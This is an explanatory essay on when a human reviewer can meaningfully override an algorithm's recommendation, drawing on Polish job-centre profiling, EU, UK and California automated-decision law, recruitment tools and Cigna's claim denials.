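# When a Human Can Really Override an AI Recommendation

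## What it means to be able to override a recommendation

A human override is a person's decision to depart from what an AI system or other algorithm has recommended. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices use software that recommends a decision in each case but leaves a member of staff to make it. That person's right to decide differently is often the main protection against the software's mistakes, but it can exist in the rules and change almost nothing in practice. Poland's job centres are an unusually well documented example.

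### Profiling in the Polish job centres

From May 2014 to June 2019, these job centres sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". The labour ministry supplied the tool, a questionnaire scored by a formula that used points and cut-offs, with no machine learning. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe its 24 questions in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018). The software filled in eight answers from data the job centre already held, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. Each answer carried points, with more points meaning a greater "distance from the labour market" or a lower "readiness" to take a job. The formula turned the totals into a profile.

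The profile determined what help an unemployed person could get. People in profile I, whom the tool rated as closest to work, mainly received job offers, though they could apply for a grant to start a business and the job centre could give them other help in justified cases. People in profile II could get the widest range of support, including training, work experience and subsidised jobs. People in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, were excluded from nearly all of this support. They were eligible only for two kinds of optional programme, which job centres hardly ever ran, and for services from outside contractors in the few places that had them. In one office that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied, counsellors met people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. Unemployed people could not appeal against their classification.

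The counsellor, however, could change it in the software, and had to type a justification to do so. A warning highlighted in green then appeared: "remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". The ministry could inspect every change. Its handbook advised counsellors that they could alter the result when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers. This advice presents the override mainly as a defence against applicants who cheat, and hardly at all as a way to correct the tool's errors.

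Counsellors seldom used the option. According to a 2015 ministry letter, they had changed the profile in 0.58% of all cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) report that in the first half-year staff accepted 99.4% of the profiles the tool generated, and that in 32% of job centres nobody changed any. They think changes probably became more common later. Even so, the share of changed profiles stayed below 4%.

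Working conditions partly explain why overrides were rare. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. In December of that year the average profiling interview, across all job centres, took 5.2 minutes, which allowed about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions and no time to ask whether the result made sense. By 2015, 69% of interviews lasted four minutes or less. Jędrzej Niklas, in *Poland* (2019), an article for AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, attributes the rarity of overrides to staff mostly lacking the time to consider a case in detail and fearing repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

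Neither reason has much to do with trust in the machine, and the most recent study of the system suggests something similar. Earlier research on human oversight had concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too heavily on automation. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four types of factor that shaped what the Polish counsellors did: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The older studies of the same job centres offer plausible examples. On policy, the ministry promoted the tool as an objective replacement for the subjective judgement of staff, then relied on that judgement to correct it. Organisational factors include caseloads and local habit. Niklas found that in many areas the computer had become the ultimate decision-maker, while elsewhere staff used it as one part of a broader diagnosis. The justification box and the green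 warning are technological factors.

Professionalism is harder to assess, and there is some disagreement about where the fault lay. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling help for an unemployed person"), has limited sympathy for counsellors who complained that a person's profile prevented them from helping. She points out that the counsellor had assigned the profile and could have changed it. In her view, the ministry's training did too little to explain that the tool was meant to assist an assessment, and many staff came to treat profiling as a bureaucratic duty. This is a fair correction to any account in which the software alone stopped counsellors from helping. But Flaszyńska also grants that individual counsellors had limited independence in their decisions. The power to change a profile is a weaker safeguard than the rules suggest if staff have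 good reasons to hesitate to use it.

### Influence that the count leaves out

Counsellors had some say in the remaining 99.42% as well as the 0.58%, because they entered most of the answers that produced the score.

Counsellors asked the questions aloud without showing applicants the permitted answers, then ticked whichever option seemed to fit. Often none did. The question about obstacles to finding work had no option for homelessness or a criminal record, though applicants brought up both. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors dealt with homelessness in three ways. Some ticked the nearest available answer, such as "too much competition". Others asked about related problems that were on the list, such as poor health. Others made sure that the person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. Counsellors also had to interpret conditional answers. If someone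 would accept a three-hour daily commute only for high enough pay, the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as readiness.

The later article *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and who worked around it without openly correcting it. The appeal of the workaround is easy to see, since changing the profile meant writing a justification and leaving an entry in the register, and a counsellor could avoid both by choosing a different answer in the questionnaire.

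The override rate does not capture any of this, so it understates how much influence counsellors had over outcomes. Nobody could check how they used that influence, and applicants were in no position to object because they could not see which boxes the counsellor had ticked. The influence was not always benign. Sending every homeless applicant to profile III withdrew help from people who plausibly needed a lot of it. Anyone judging an override right therefore needs to know who supplies the algorithm's inputs before drawing conclusions from the number of overrides.

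### The terms

A recommendation is an output of an AI or other algorithm that proposes a decision in a particular case, such as the profile on the counsellor's screen in the Polish example. The reviewer is the person who receives the recommendation and formally decides. An override is a decision by the reviewer that differs from the recommendation. A counsellor who changed profile III to profile II therefore overrode the recommendation, but one who picked answers until the software proposed profile II did not, because the final decision matched the recommendation.

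Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. People often apply the term too broadly, to any case in which a human accepts a bad recommendation. A counsellor who accepts profile III because the computer produced it, without wondering whether it fits, shows automation bias. Another counsellor may think profile III is wrong but accept it because forty people are waiting and the ministry can see every change. That is not automation bias, because the counsellor did check the recommendation. The two cases need different remedies. Training in critical thinking may help the first counsellor, but it would not help the second, who already knew the profile was wrong.

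### The counterfactual test

An override is meaningful if, had the recommendation been wrong, the reviewer would have noticed, been able to act, and changed the outcome. Otherwise it is nominal, meaning that the right to override exists on paper but would not change the outcome in practice. Counting overrides cannot directly show whether the right is meaningful, because it matters most in cases that may not have come up yet.

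The test needs a standard for what "wrong" means, and in Poland that standard was not obvious. The tool was meant to measure "employment potential", which nobody can observe directly, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues show that the ministry never properly tested whether the scores measured it. The law did supply a standard. The statute, as quoted in a 2018 ruling by Poland's constitutional court (Trybunał Konstytucyjny), required the job centre to set a profile, meaning the range of help appropriate to the person's needs. By that standard, a recommendation was wrong when it shut someone out of help they needed, and a counsellor could form a view on that without knowing anything about the scoring.

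To correct a wrong recommendation, a reviewer must notice the error, act on it and change the outcome. The chance of correction is the chance of noticing, times the chance of acting once the error is noticed, times the chance that the action has an effect. If each of these is 70%, the product is about 34%, and roughly two errors in three survive. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight written by researchers from several disciplines. They argue that, to intervene, an overseer must have both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and the control to carry it out. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

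A Polish survey offers unusually direct evidence on the middle hurdle, acting on an error once noticed. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one profiling staff member in each of 190 job centres what they did when the automatic result seemed wrong.

| When the result seemed wrong, the respondent corrected it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 9% |
| Mostly not | 24% |
| In half of cases | 9% |
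| Mostly | 40% |
| Always | 18% |

A third of the respondents usually or always let stand a result they believed was mistaken. For them, in those cases, the right to override was close to nominal. It meant much more for the 58% who said they mostly or always corrected such results. People tend to describe their own conduct favorably, so the true picture may be worse. The survey question also covered only errors that respondents had noticed, so it doesn't show how many they missed in a four-minute interview.

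Finally, an override has to change something for the person concerned. Moving someone from profile III to profile II made that person eligible for training or a subsidised job, but job centres did not have the money to help everyone who was eligible, so counsellors chose among them. Job centres with better employment figures received extra funds that they could pay out as bonuses, so managers rewarded placements, which favoured the applicants most likely to find work anyway. A person could therefore be moved to a better profile and still get no more help. Whoever applies the test has to check what happened to the person after the profile was changed.

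### Why a low override rate does not settle the matter

The 0.58% rate alone doesn't prove that the Polish override was nominal, because reviewers who face good recommendations have little to override. Staff would override 0.5% of profiles if one in 200 were wrong and they caught it every time, but also if 100 in 200 were wrong and they caught only one.

The ministry drew the opposite conclusion. In statistical reports examined by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, it took the absence of mass objections from staff as a sign that the tool worked. It proposed to rely on the counsellors' intuition, treating each correction as a sign of a faulty measurement. Because corrections were so rare, the measurements looked sound. Yet the same documents show that the ministry knew staff avoided making corrections. Its argument works only if counsellors would have objected to bad profiles, which is what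 the test is meant to check and what the ministry had reason to doubt.

The Polish rate is suspicious in light of other evidence. Auditors and researchers found that applicants struggled to understand the questions. Of the 327 job centres that answered a ministry survey in 2016, 44.6% said that profiling did not help them target support better. Staff told researchers in 2019 that they sometimes left apparent errors uncorrected. It is therefore hard to believe that more than 99 in 100 profiles deserved acceptance. But nobody knows how many were wrong, so the share of errors that counsellors caught is also unknown.

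Whether someone can meaningfully override a recommendation depends on more than the system itself. Half of the counsellors had used the override option at least once, but a third of the offices had not used it at all in the first half-year. The same software may have left counsellors a real choice in some towns but not in others. The type of error can also matter, since a reviewer has a better chance of catching a glaring mistake than a subtle one.

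### Four conditions

The Polish case suggests that a reviewer needs four things: authority, time, information, and bearable consequences for dissenting. Wagner and colleagues (2025) ask similar questions about humans in the loop of automated decisions in general: which options the person has, what data inform the decision, whether there is enough time, and what accountability and liability come with it.

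Authority means that the reviewer may decide differently and that the different decision counts. The Polish statute gave this power to the job centre, and the counsellor could exercise it through the software, so formal authority was strong at the moment of classification but weaker afterwards. The labour minister's regulation on profiling, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (Minister Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2014), allowed the job centre to set a new profile if the person's situation changed, and required it to do so if the person's individual action plan ended without a job. Flaszyńska gives the maximum length of that plan for profile III as 720 days. Someone wrongly placed in that profile from the start, whose situation never changed, might therefore wait almost two years for the compulsory new profile. Whether a reviewer's powers satisfy data protection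 law is a separate question that depends on that law's own definitions.

To be able to override a recommendation, staff need enough time to check it as well as process the case. Soon after profiling was launched, one understaffed office handled 60 to 70 people a day, at roughly seven minutes each, because it had to profile everyone already on the register along with the new arrivals. The reform had added this duty without adding staff.

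The counsellors were in some respects well placed to gather information, because they interviewed applicants in person and could learn things that the questionnaire had no room for. Such private information, meaning facts about a case that the reviewer has and the algorithm does not, is the most obvious reason to keep a human in the process. In the 2019 survey, 61% of staff said that at least half of their interviews involved situations that the list of answers did not cover. But an interview has to bring such facts out, and many took place in open-plan offices or rooms shared with other staff, where an applicant might well prefer not to mention an illness or a prison sentence.

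The burden of disagreeing is the condition that people most easily overlook when they design an override right, perhaps because no rule mentions it. Accepting the Polish recommendation required no explanation. Rejecting it required a written one, monitored by the ministry, from a counsellor with more than 200 other people to look after. A counsellor who moved a person from profile III to profile II also had to see that client every week or so instead of twice a year. One counsellor told the researchers that people in profile III were a relief because she did not have to take care of them. The ministry eventually tried to encourage corrections by adding a list of ready-made justifications, which saved counsellors some typing but did not reduce the extra meetings.

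## What the law requires of the human reviewer

Data protection law in the EU and the UK sets special rules for solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. The rules apply when a decision has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way, for instance by refusing them a loan or cutting off their income from a platform. Because the rules do not apply when a reviewer is meaningfully involved, organisations have a strong incentive to add one. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what the reviewer must be able to do and must actually do.

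### How a reviewer takes a decision out of the rules

The central provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that it reads like an individual right but works as a general ban on solely automated decisions with significant effects. The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

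The legal effect of human review therefore depends on when it happens. If a reviewer considers the case before the decision takes effect, the ban does not apply to the decision. Review that happens afterwards, because the person complained, is a safeguard, and the decision still counts as automated.

Levitina points out that an organisation can read Article 22 narrowly, conclude that it doesn't apply because a human reviews the decision, and tell people nothing about the automated part of the process. People who don't know that software scored them can't complain that the reviewer approved the score without checking it. The GDPR's general duties still apply to partly automated decisions, but without that disclosure a token review is very hard to detect from outside.

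In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator CNIL, which had received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated decisions because no human intervened. PPC Land calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the fine was about 46% of the legal maximum.

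Uber has appealed. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If the regulator has its facts right, this is an easy case because there was no human review to assess. The chance to dispute a suspension would not change that conclusion, because it comes after the driver has stopped earning. Cases in which a person approved the decision are harder to judge.

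### The European tests

The basic test comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued jointly in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result.

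A reviewer can easily have authority without competence, or the reverse. A junior clerk may see that a risk score is wrong but have no power to depart from it, while her director has the power but doesn't know how to read the score. Authority and competence concern the reviewer's position, but the warning about routinely applied profiles concerns what the reviewer does with that position. The guidelines call for both but don't specify how much influence is enough, and later cases have depended largely on that question.

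In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

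The ruling matters to anyone who relies on a reviewer, because a score can be the decision even when a bank employee has the formal last word. It also closes a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the agency would have fallen outside Article 22, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. But the court set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A bank whose staff examine each application and nearly always agree with an accurate score could look, from the refusals alone, much like a bank whose staff examine nothing. A high rate of agreement is legally risky under the ruling, and the court did not say what else would show that the staff had exercised real judgement.

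Algorithms that only choose which cases a person should examine carry less legal risk. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch public bodies could use automated risk selection without a specific law if meaningful human review followed and they had checked beforehand for the risk of discrimination. Under this advice, the lawfulness of such a system depends almost entirely on the quality of the review.

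The Amsterdam appeal court examined such a review in April 2023, in a case that drivers had brought against Uber, separate from the later fine. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious behaviour, and Uber said that a specialist team then investigated and that two employees had to agree before a driver lost the account permanently. A lower court had accepted this as human involvement in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human part was little more than a symbolic act. Among other things, it noted that Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge its reviewers had.

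Uber could describe a procedure with named roles and a double check, which is more than many organisations could do, but it failed because it didn't show that the employees' work had made a difference in these drivers' cases. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore expect to have to prove what they did, which will be hard if it has kept only a flow chart and a record of who confirmed each decision.

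Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would state that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. The governments of the member states negotiate through the Council of the EU, and a draft compromise there in early 2026 appeared to drop the restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) records, but talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance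 but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two agree on a text, the existing article applies.

### The new British rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it, replacing Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply to earlier decisions.

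Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other solely automated decisions with significant effects, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

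Under Article 22D, ministers can declare by regulation that a given kind of human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The law enforcement provisions of the *Data Protection Act 2018* contain the same definition and give ministers the same power, but cover only decisions with adverse effects. Parliament has to approve such regulations, but a government that found the test inconvenient for some public service could ask Parliament to lower it without passing a new act.

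The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had said that a final version would follow in the summer, according to *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), an advisory by the law firm Arnold & Porter. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In the firm's summary, meaningful involvement under the draft means active review before a decision takes effect, not a token sign-off. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

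The change gives employers less reason to present nominal review as a human decision. Under the old ban, an employer that admitted its rejections were automated might have been admitting to something unlawful. Now it can often admit this if it provides the safeguards. Those safeguards still create some work, since the employer must tell thousands of rejected applicants that they may contest the decision. An employer can avoid that work by maintaining that a manager decided.

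### Green candidates and red candidates

The ICO's recruitment study, *Meaningful human involvement*, is the most detailed official account of real reviewers at work. Most of the employers the regulator engaged with believed that their tools only supported decisions. These tools typically analysed written answers or skills tests and scored each candidate for "fit", using weights that the recruiter had set. Hiring managers were supposed to look at the scores on a dashboard and select people for the next stage themselves. The evidence suggested that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

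The regulator gives the example of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. She prioritizes the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator concludes that she has rubber-stamped these rejections, which makes them solely automated decisions.

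This manager has the authority to advance a red candidate, is as competent to judge red candidates as any others, and has the relevant information one click away. A test based only on her position would pass every decision she makes. But in the red cases she doesn't really consider whether the score was appropriate, and the regulator treats that as decisive. A reviewer must exercise their authority in each case, though they may still agree with the tool. In another example, a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, as well as other material such as CVs, and then decides about each person. The regulator accepts this as meaningful involvement without asking how often he departs from the tool's ranking.

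One recruitment process can therefore contain both real and nominal review. Leaving aside the amber group, suppose a tool recommends interviewing 40 green candidates and rejecting 200 red ones. The manager reads the green files carefully and turns down 15, then rejects all 200 red candidates at a glance. She has overridden 15 of 240 recommendations, about 6%, which is more than ten times the rate the Polish ministry reported in 2015. Yet by the regulator's reasoning, 200 of the 240 decisions, or 83%, were solely automated. If one in 20 of the red candidates was suitable, ten people missed an interview because of errors she had no realistic chance of catching. The overall override rate would not show this. Reviewers need to examine the unfavourable recommendations, and anyone who checks on reviewers should count those cases separately.

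An employer must either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate or apply the safeguards for automated decisions. The regulator says that choosing the weights and configuring the model is not enough, because people do this long before anyone considers a particular candidate and it cannot change a specific outcome. Giving careful attention to the successful candidates is not enough either.

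These findings also cast doubt on the official figures for how common automated decisions are. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they made such decisions in 2024. It infers that the true prevalence is low because many systems keep a human involved. It also cites a government survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs, though only 67% reported significant checking. But the employers in the recruitment study also believed they had humans involved, and the regulator thought many of them were wrong. Figures based on organisations' own accounts of human involvement probably miss many decisions in which the review is only nominal. The recruitment report also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by the background-checking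 company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

### The AI Act and California

The EU's AI Act imposes duties for certain "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Those duties still apply when a human makes the decision. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* points out that a recruitment tool can be high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

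Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Support arguably includes enough time, but the article doesn't say so.

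These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cooley, a law firm, attributes the delay mainly to technical standards arriving late. Stand-alone systems on the EU market before the new date will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that an employer buys in 2027 and does not substantially modify could therefore remain outside Article 14 for years, although the GDPR applies to its decisions from the start.

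The two laws also differ in scope. The AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Polish profiling tool, with its fixed points and cut-offs, would probably have fallen outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of personal data whatever the technology.

As under the GDPR, a human reviewer can take a decision outside California's rules on automated decisions, but California spells out what the reviewer must do. The rules are part of California Privacy Protection Agency regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with them. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the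 business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All of these conditions must hold at once. The manager who glances at red candidates would fail in California too, because a glance is not an analysis. An auditor can check the California wording item by item, which is a practical advantage over "meaningful". But the wording sets no standard for how thorough the analysis must be or how long it should take.

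### Authority with conditions attached

Reviewers often have the authority to make only some kinds of overrides. For example, Spain's police use a tool called VioGén to assess the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. It calculates a risk level from a questionnaire that an officer fills in, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers could raise the calculated level but not lower it. An external audit found that they followed the system in 95% of cases, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in EU institutions.

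There is a reasonable case for the one-way rule, because a woman may be killed if her risk is underestimated. The rule gives officers real power to correct underestimates but none to correct overestimates, which can also do harm if the police have too few officers to protect everybody the tool rates as high-risk. The rule also affects how to read the 95%. If officers kept to the rule, they only ever raised the risk level, and the cases in which they followed the system include any in which an officer thought the level too high but could not lower it. Some of that agreement may therefore have been compulsory. Anyone describing an override right should state which changes it allows and assess it separately for each direction of error.

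A second signature can likewise make an override harder or easier, depending on which decision requires it. If a reviewer needs a supervisor's approval to depart from the recommendation but not to follow it, every disagreement takes extra time and exposes her to a colleague's judgement. If the supervisor approves only half of her correct overrides, half of the errors she has caught remain, and she may well stop asking. A UK Home Office immigration tool makes dissent harder in a similar way by requiring officials to explain only their disagreements. The AI Act makes overrides easier for systems that identify people remotely by their face or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one doubtful reviewer can prevent action.

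Even the value of requiring two people depends on what they do. Uber's procedure also required two employees to agree before a driver permanently lost an account, but the Amsterdam court was not persuaded by this safeguard. The EDPS distinguishes between a second person who checks the first one's decision and two people who assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's view. Independent assessment is less prone to bias from the first reviewer's decision, but if both reviewers see the same recommendation, it can still influence them both.

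Managers can also take away authority that the rules grant. The EDPS reports that in some Polish job centres, local managers discouraged or even prohibited counsellors from changing the profile because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Both the law and the software allowed these changes, so an assessor would have to ask the staff to learn of the restriction.

### What the tests ask for

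The table compares the tests by what each one expressly asks about the reviewer.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | All relevant data | Yes, actual influence on the result |
| SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Indirectly, through how strongly the user draws on the score |
| Amsterdam ruling, 2023 | Not the main issue | Yes, reviewers' qualifications | No | Not the main issue | Yes, proof that the review mattered |
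| UK Article 22A, as the ICO applies it to recruitment | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Scores, answers and other factors | Yes, for each candidate |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, with training | Not by name | Enough to understand the system and its output | No test for each decision |
| California regulations | Yes | Yes, ability to interpret the output | No | The output and other relevant information | Yes, review and analysis |
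| EDPS paper, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, better decisions |

Most rows in the table include authority and competence, but only the EDPS paper, which is not law, explicitly calls for sufficient time. No rule in the table specifies how many minutes a case needs. A rushed review can still fail a legal test indirectly, as when the British regulator concluded that managers facing a high volume of applications were unlikely to look at the low scorers.

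The tests also mix two kinds of standard. A capability standard concerns what the reviewer could do, and the AI Act mostly sets standards of this kind. An organisation can meet them before the first case arrives by appointing suitable people and buying software with an override function. A conduct standard concerns what the reviewer did, as in the Amsterdam ruling and the recruitment findings, and an organisation can only meet it case by case. Capability is easier to inspect, but it proves little about whether reviewers use it. Their conduct is closer to what matters to the person affected, but checking it requires records, and a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. The Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance includes two checks that are harder to fake. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic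 decisions* reports that the regulator advised organisations to monitor how often reviewers reject the algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for further investigation, and to insert misleading data or outcomes to see whether reviewers notice.

A reviewer can satisfy both kinds of standard and still fail to protect anyone. The Polish counsellor discussed earlier thinks that profile III is wrong but accepts it because the ministry can see every change, so by the counterfactual test her right to override is nominal. Yet she knows how to read the profile, has analysed it alongside what the applicant told her, and has the authority to change it, which is enough for human involvement under the Californian definition. The British regulator asks whether a reviewer has real influence and the discretion to alter the decision. That leaves more room to object, but its worked examples concern managers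 who did not look, and she did. Under these standards, it is easier to show that a reviewer was inattentive than that she was afraid to make a change.

The EDPS paper sets a higher standard. It defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, such as preventing harm or promoting fairness. It borrows four conditions from earlier research: a means to intervene, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. It adds that operators can exercise that agency only if they do not fear consequences from their employer, a condition the counsellor's case clearly does not meet.

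The paper states that it does not interpret the law, and its definitions would be difficult to enforce as they stand. A conscientious recruiter who reads every file, but whose changes make the selection no better on average, would satisfy the British regulator but not meet the Supervisor's definition. A court could not tell whether a recruiter's changes improved the selection without evidence of which recommendations were wrong, and organisations seldom collect that evidence. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that people can perform the oversight such laws require.

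## How much time a review needs

Of the four conditions for a meaningful override, time is the easiest to check, because most of the work is arithmetic.

### The time budget

The time available per case is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of cases. Only time that they actually spend on cases counts, so meetings, training and breaks come off first. The time needed per case has two parts. Reviewers read every case, and when they override they also need extra time to gather evidence, write a justification or consult a colleague. On average, then:

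time needed per case = reading time + (override rate × extra time per override)

Reviewers keep up with their work only if the time needed is no more than the time available. The highest override rate they can sustain is therefore:

highest override rate = (time available − reading time) ÷ extra time per override

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for 240 cases, or 90 seconds each. Reading a case takes 60 seconds and an override takes another 600. She can override at most (90 − 60) ÷ 600 = 5% of the cases, or 12 a day, without falling behind. That limit stays the same however many recommendations are wrong. If 10% are wrong, she can correct at most half of the 24 errors, even if she notices every one. If 20% are wrong, she can correct at most a quarter.

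| Time available per case | Reading time | Extra time per override | Highest override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 600 seconds | 5% |
| 90 seconds | 85 seconds | 600 seconds | 0.8% |
| 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 600 seconds | 10% |
| 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 300 seconds | 10% |
| 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 600 seconds | 10% |

The last three rows all double the ceiling, but a reviewer who halves her reading time will probably notice fewer errors that call for an override. Making an override quicker or adding time doesn't have this drawback.

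The reading time in the formula has to be the time a competent person needs to notice an error. An organisation that uses the current average will nearly always conclude that it has enough staff time, because staff have already shortened their reading to keep up with the queue, as the Polish counsellors probably did in their four-minute interviews. A better method is to time experienced staff as they assess a sample of cases without a deadline.

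Even then, the ceiling is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer never overrides a recommendation that was right. She will also feel time pressure long before she reaches 5%, since each override takes as long as reading ten other cases. And ample time shows only that she could override often enough, not whether she does.

### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is software that the American health insurer Cigna uses to check bills for tests and treatments that patients have already had. It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one that Cigna accepts as grounds for the procedure. If so, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who formally decides whether to deny it. The software only matches codes and uses no machine learning. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx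 is even an "algorithm".

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had used this process to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each and more than 2,000 hours, roughly a full-time year, at one minute each. She could not have read those patients' files in the time, however conscientious she was.

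Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna says that the process covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that the software approves 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. But Cigna's published reply does not address the 1.2-second figure or offer another.

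The 94% figure doesn't help much, because it describes claims that no doctor sees. The override question depends on what happened to the other 6%. Cigna's better argument, from a statement read on PBS, is that automation leaves medical directors more time for complex reviews. If the codes really settle a claim, reviewing it wastes a doctor's time. In that case, the honest course would be to call the denial automated rather than present it as a doctor's decision.

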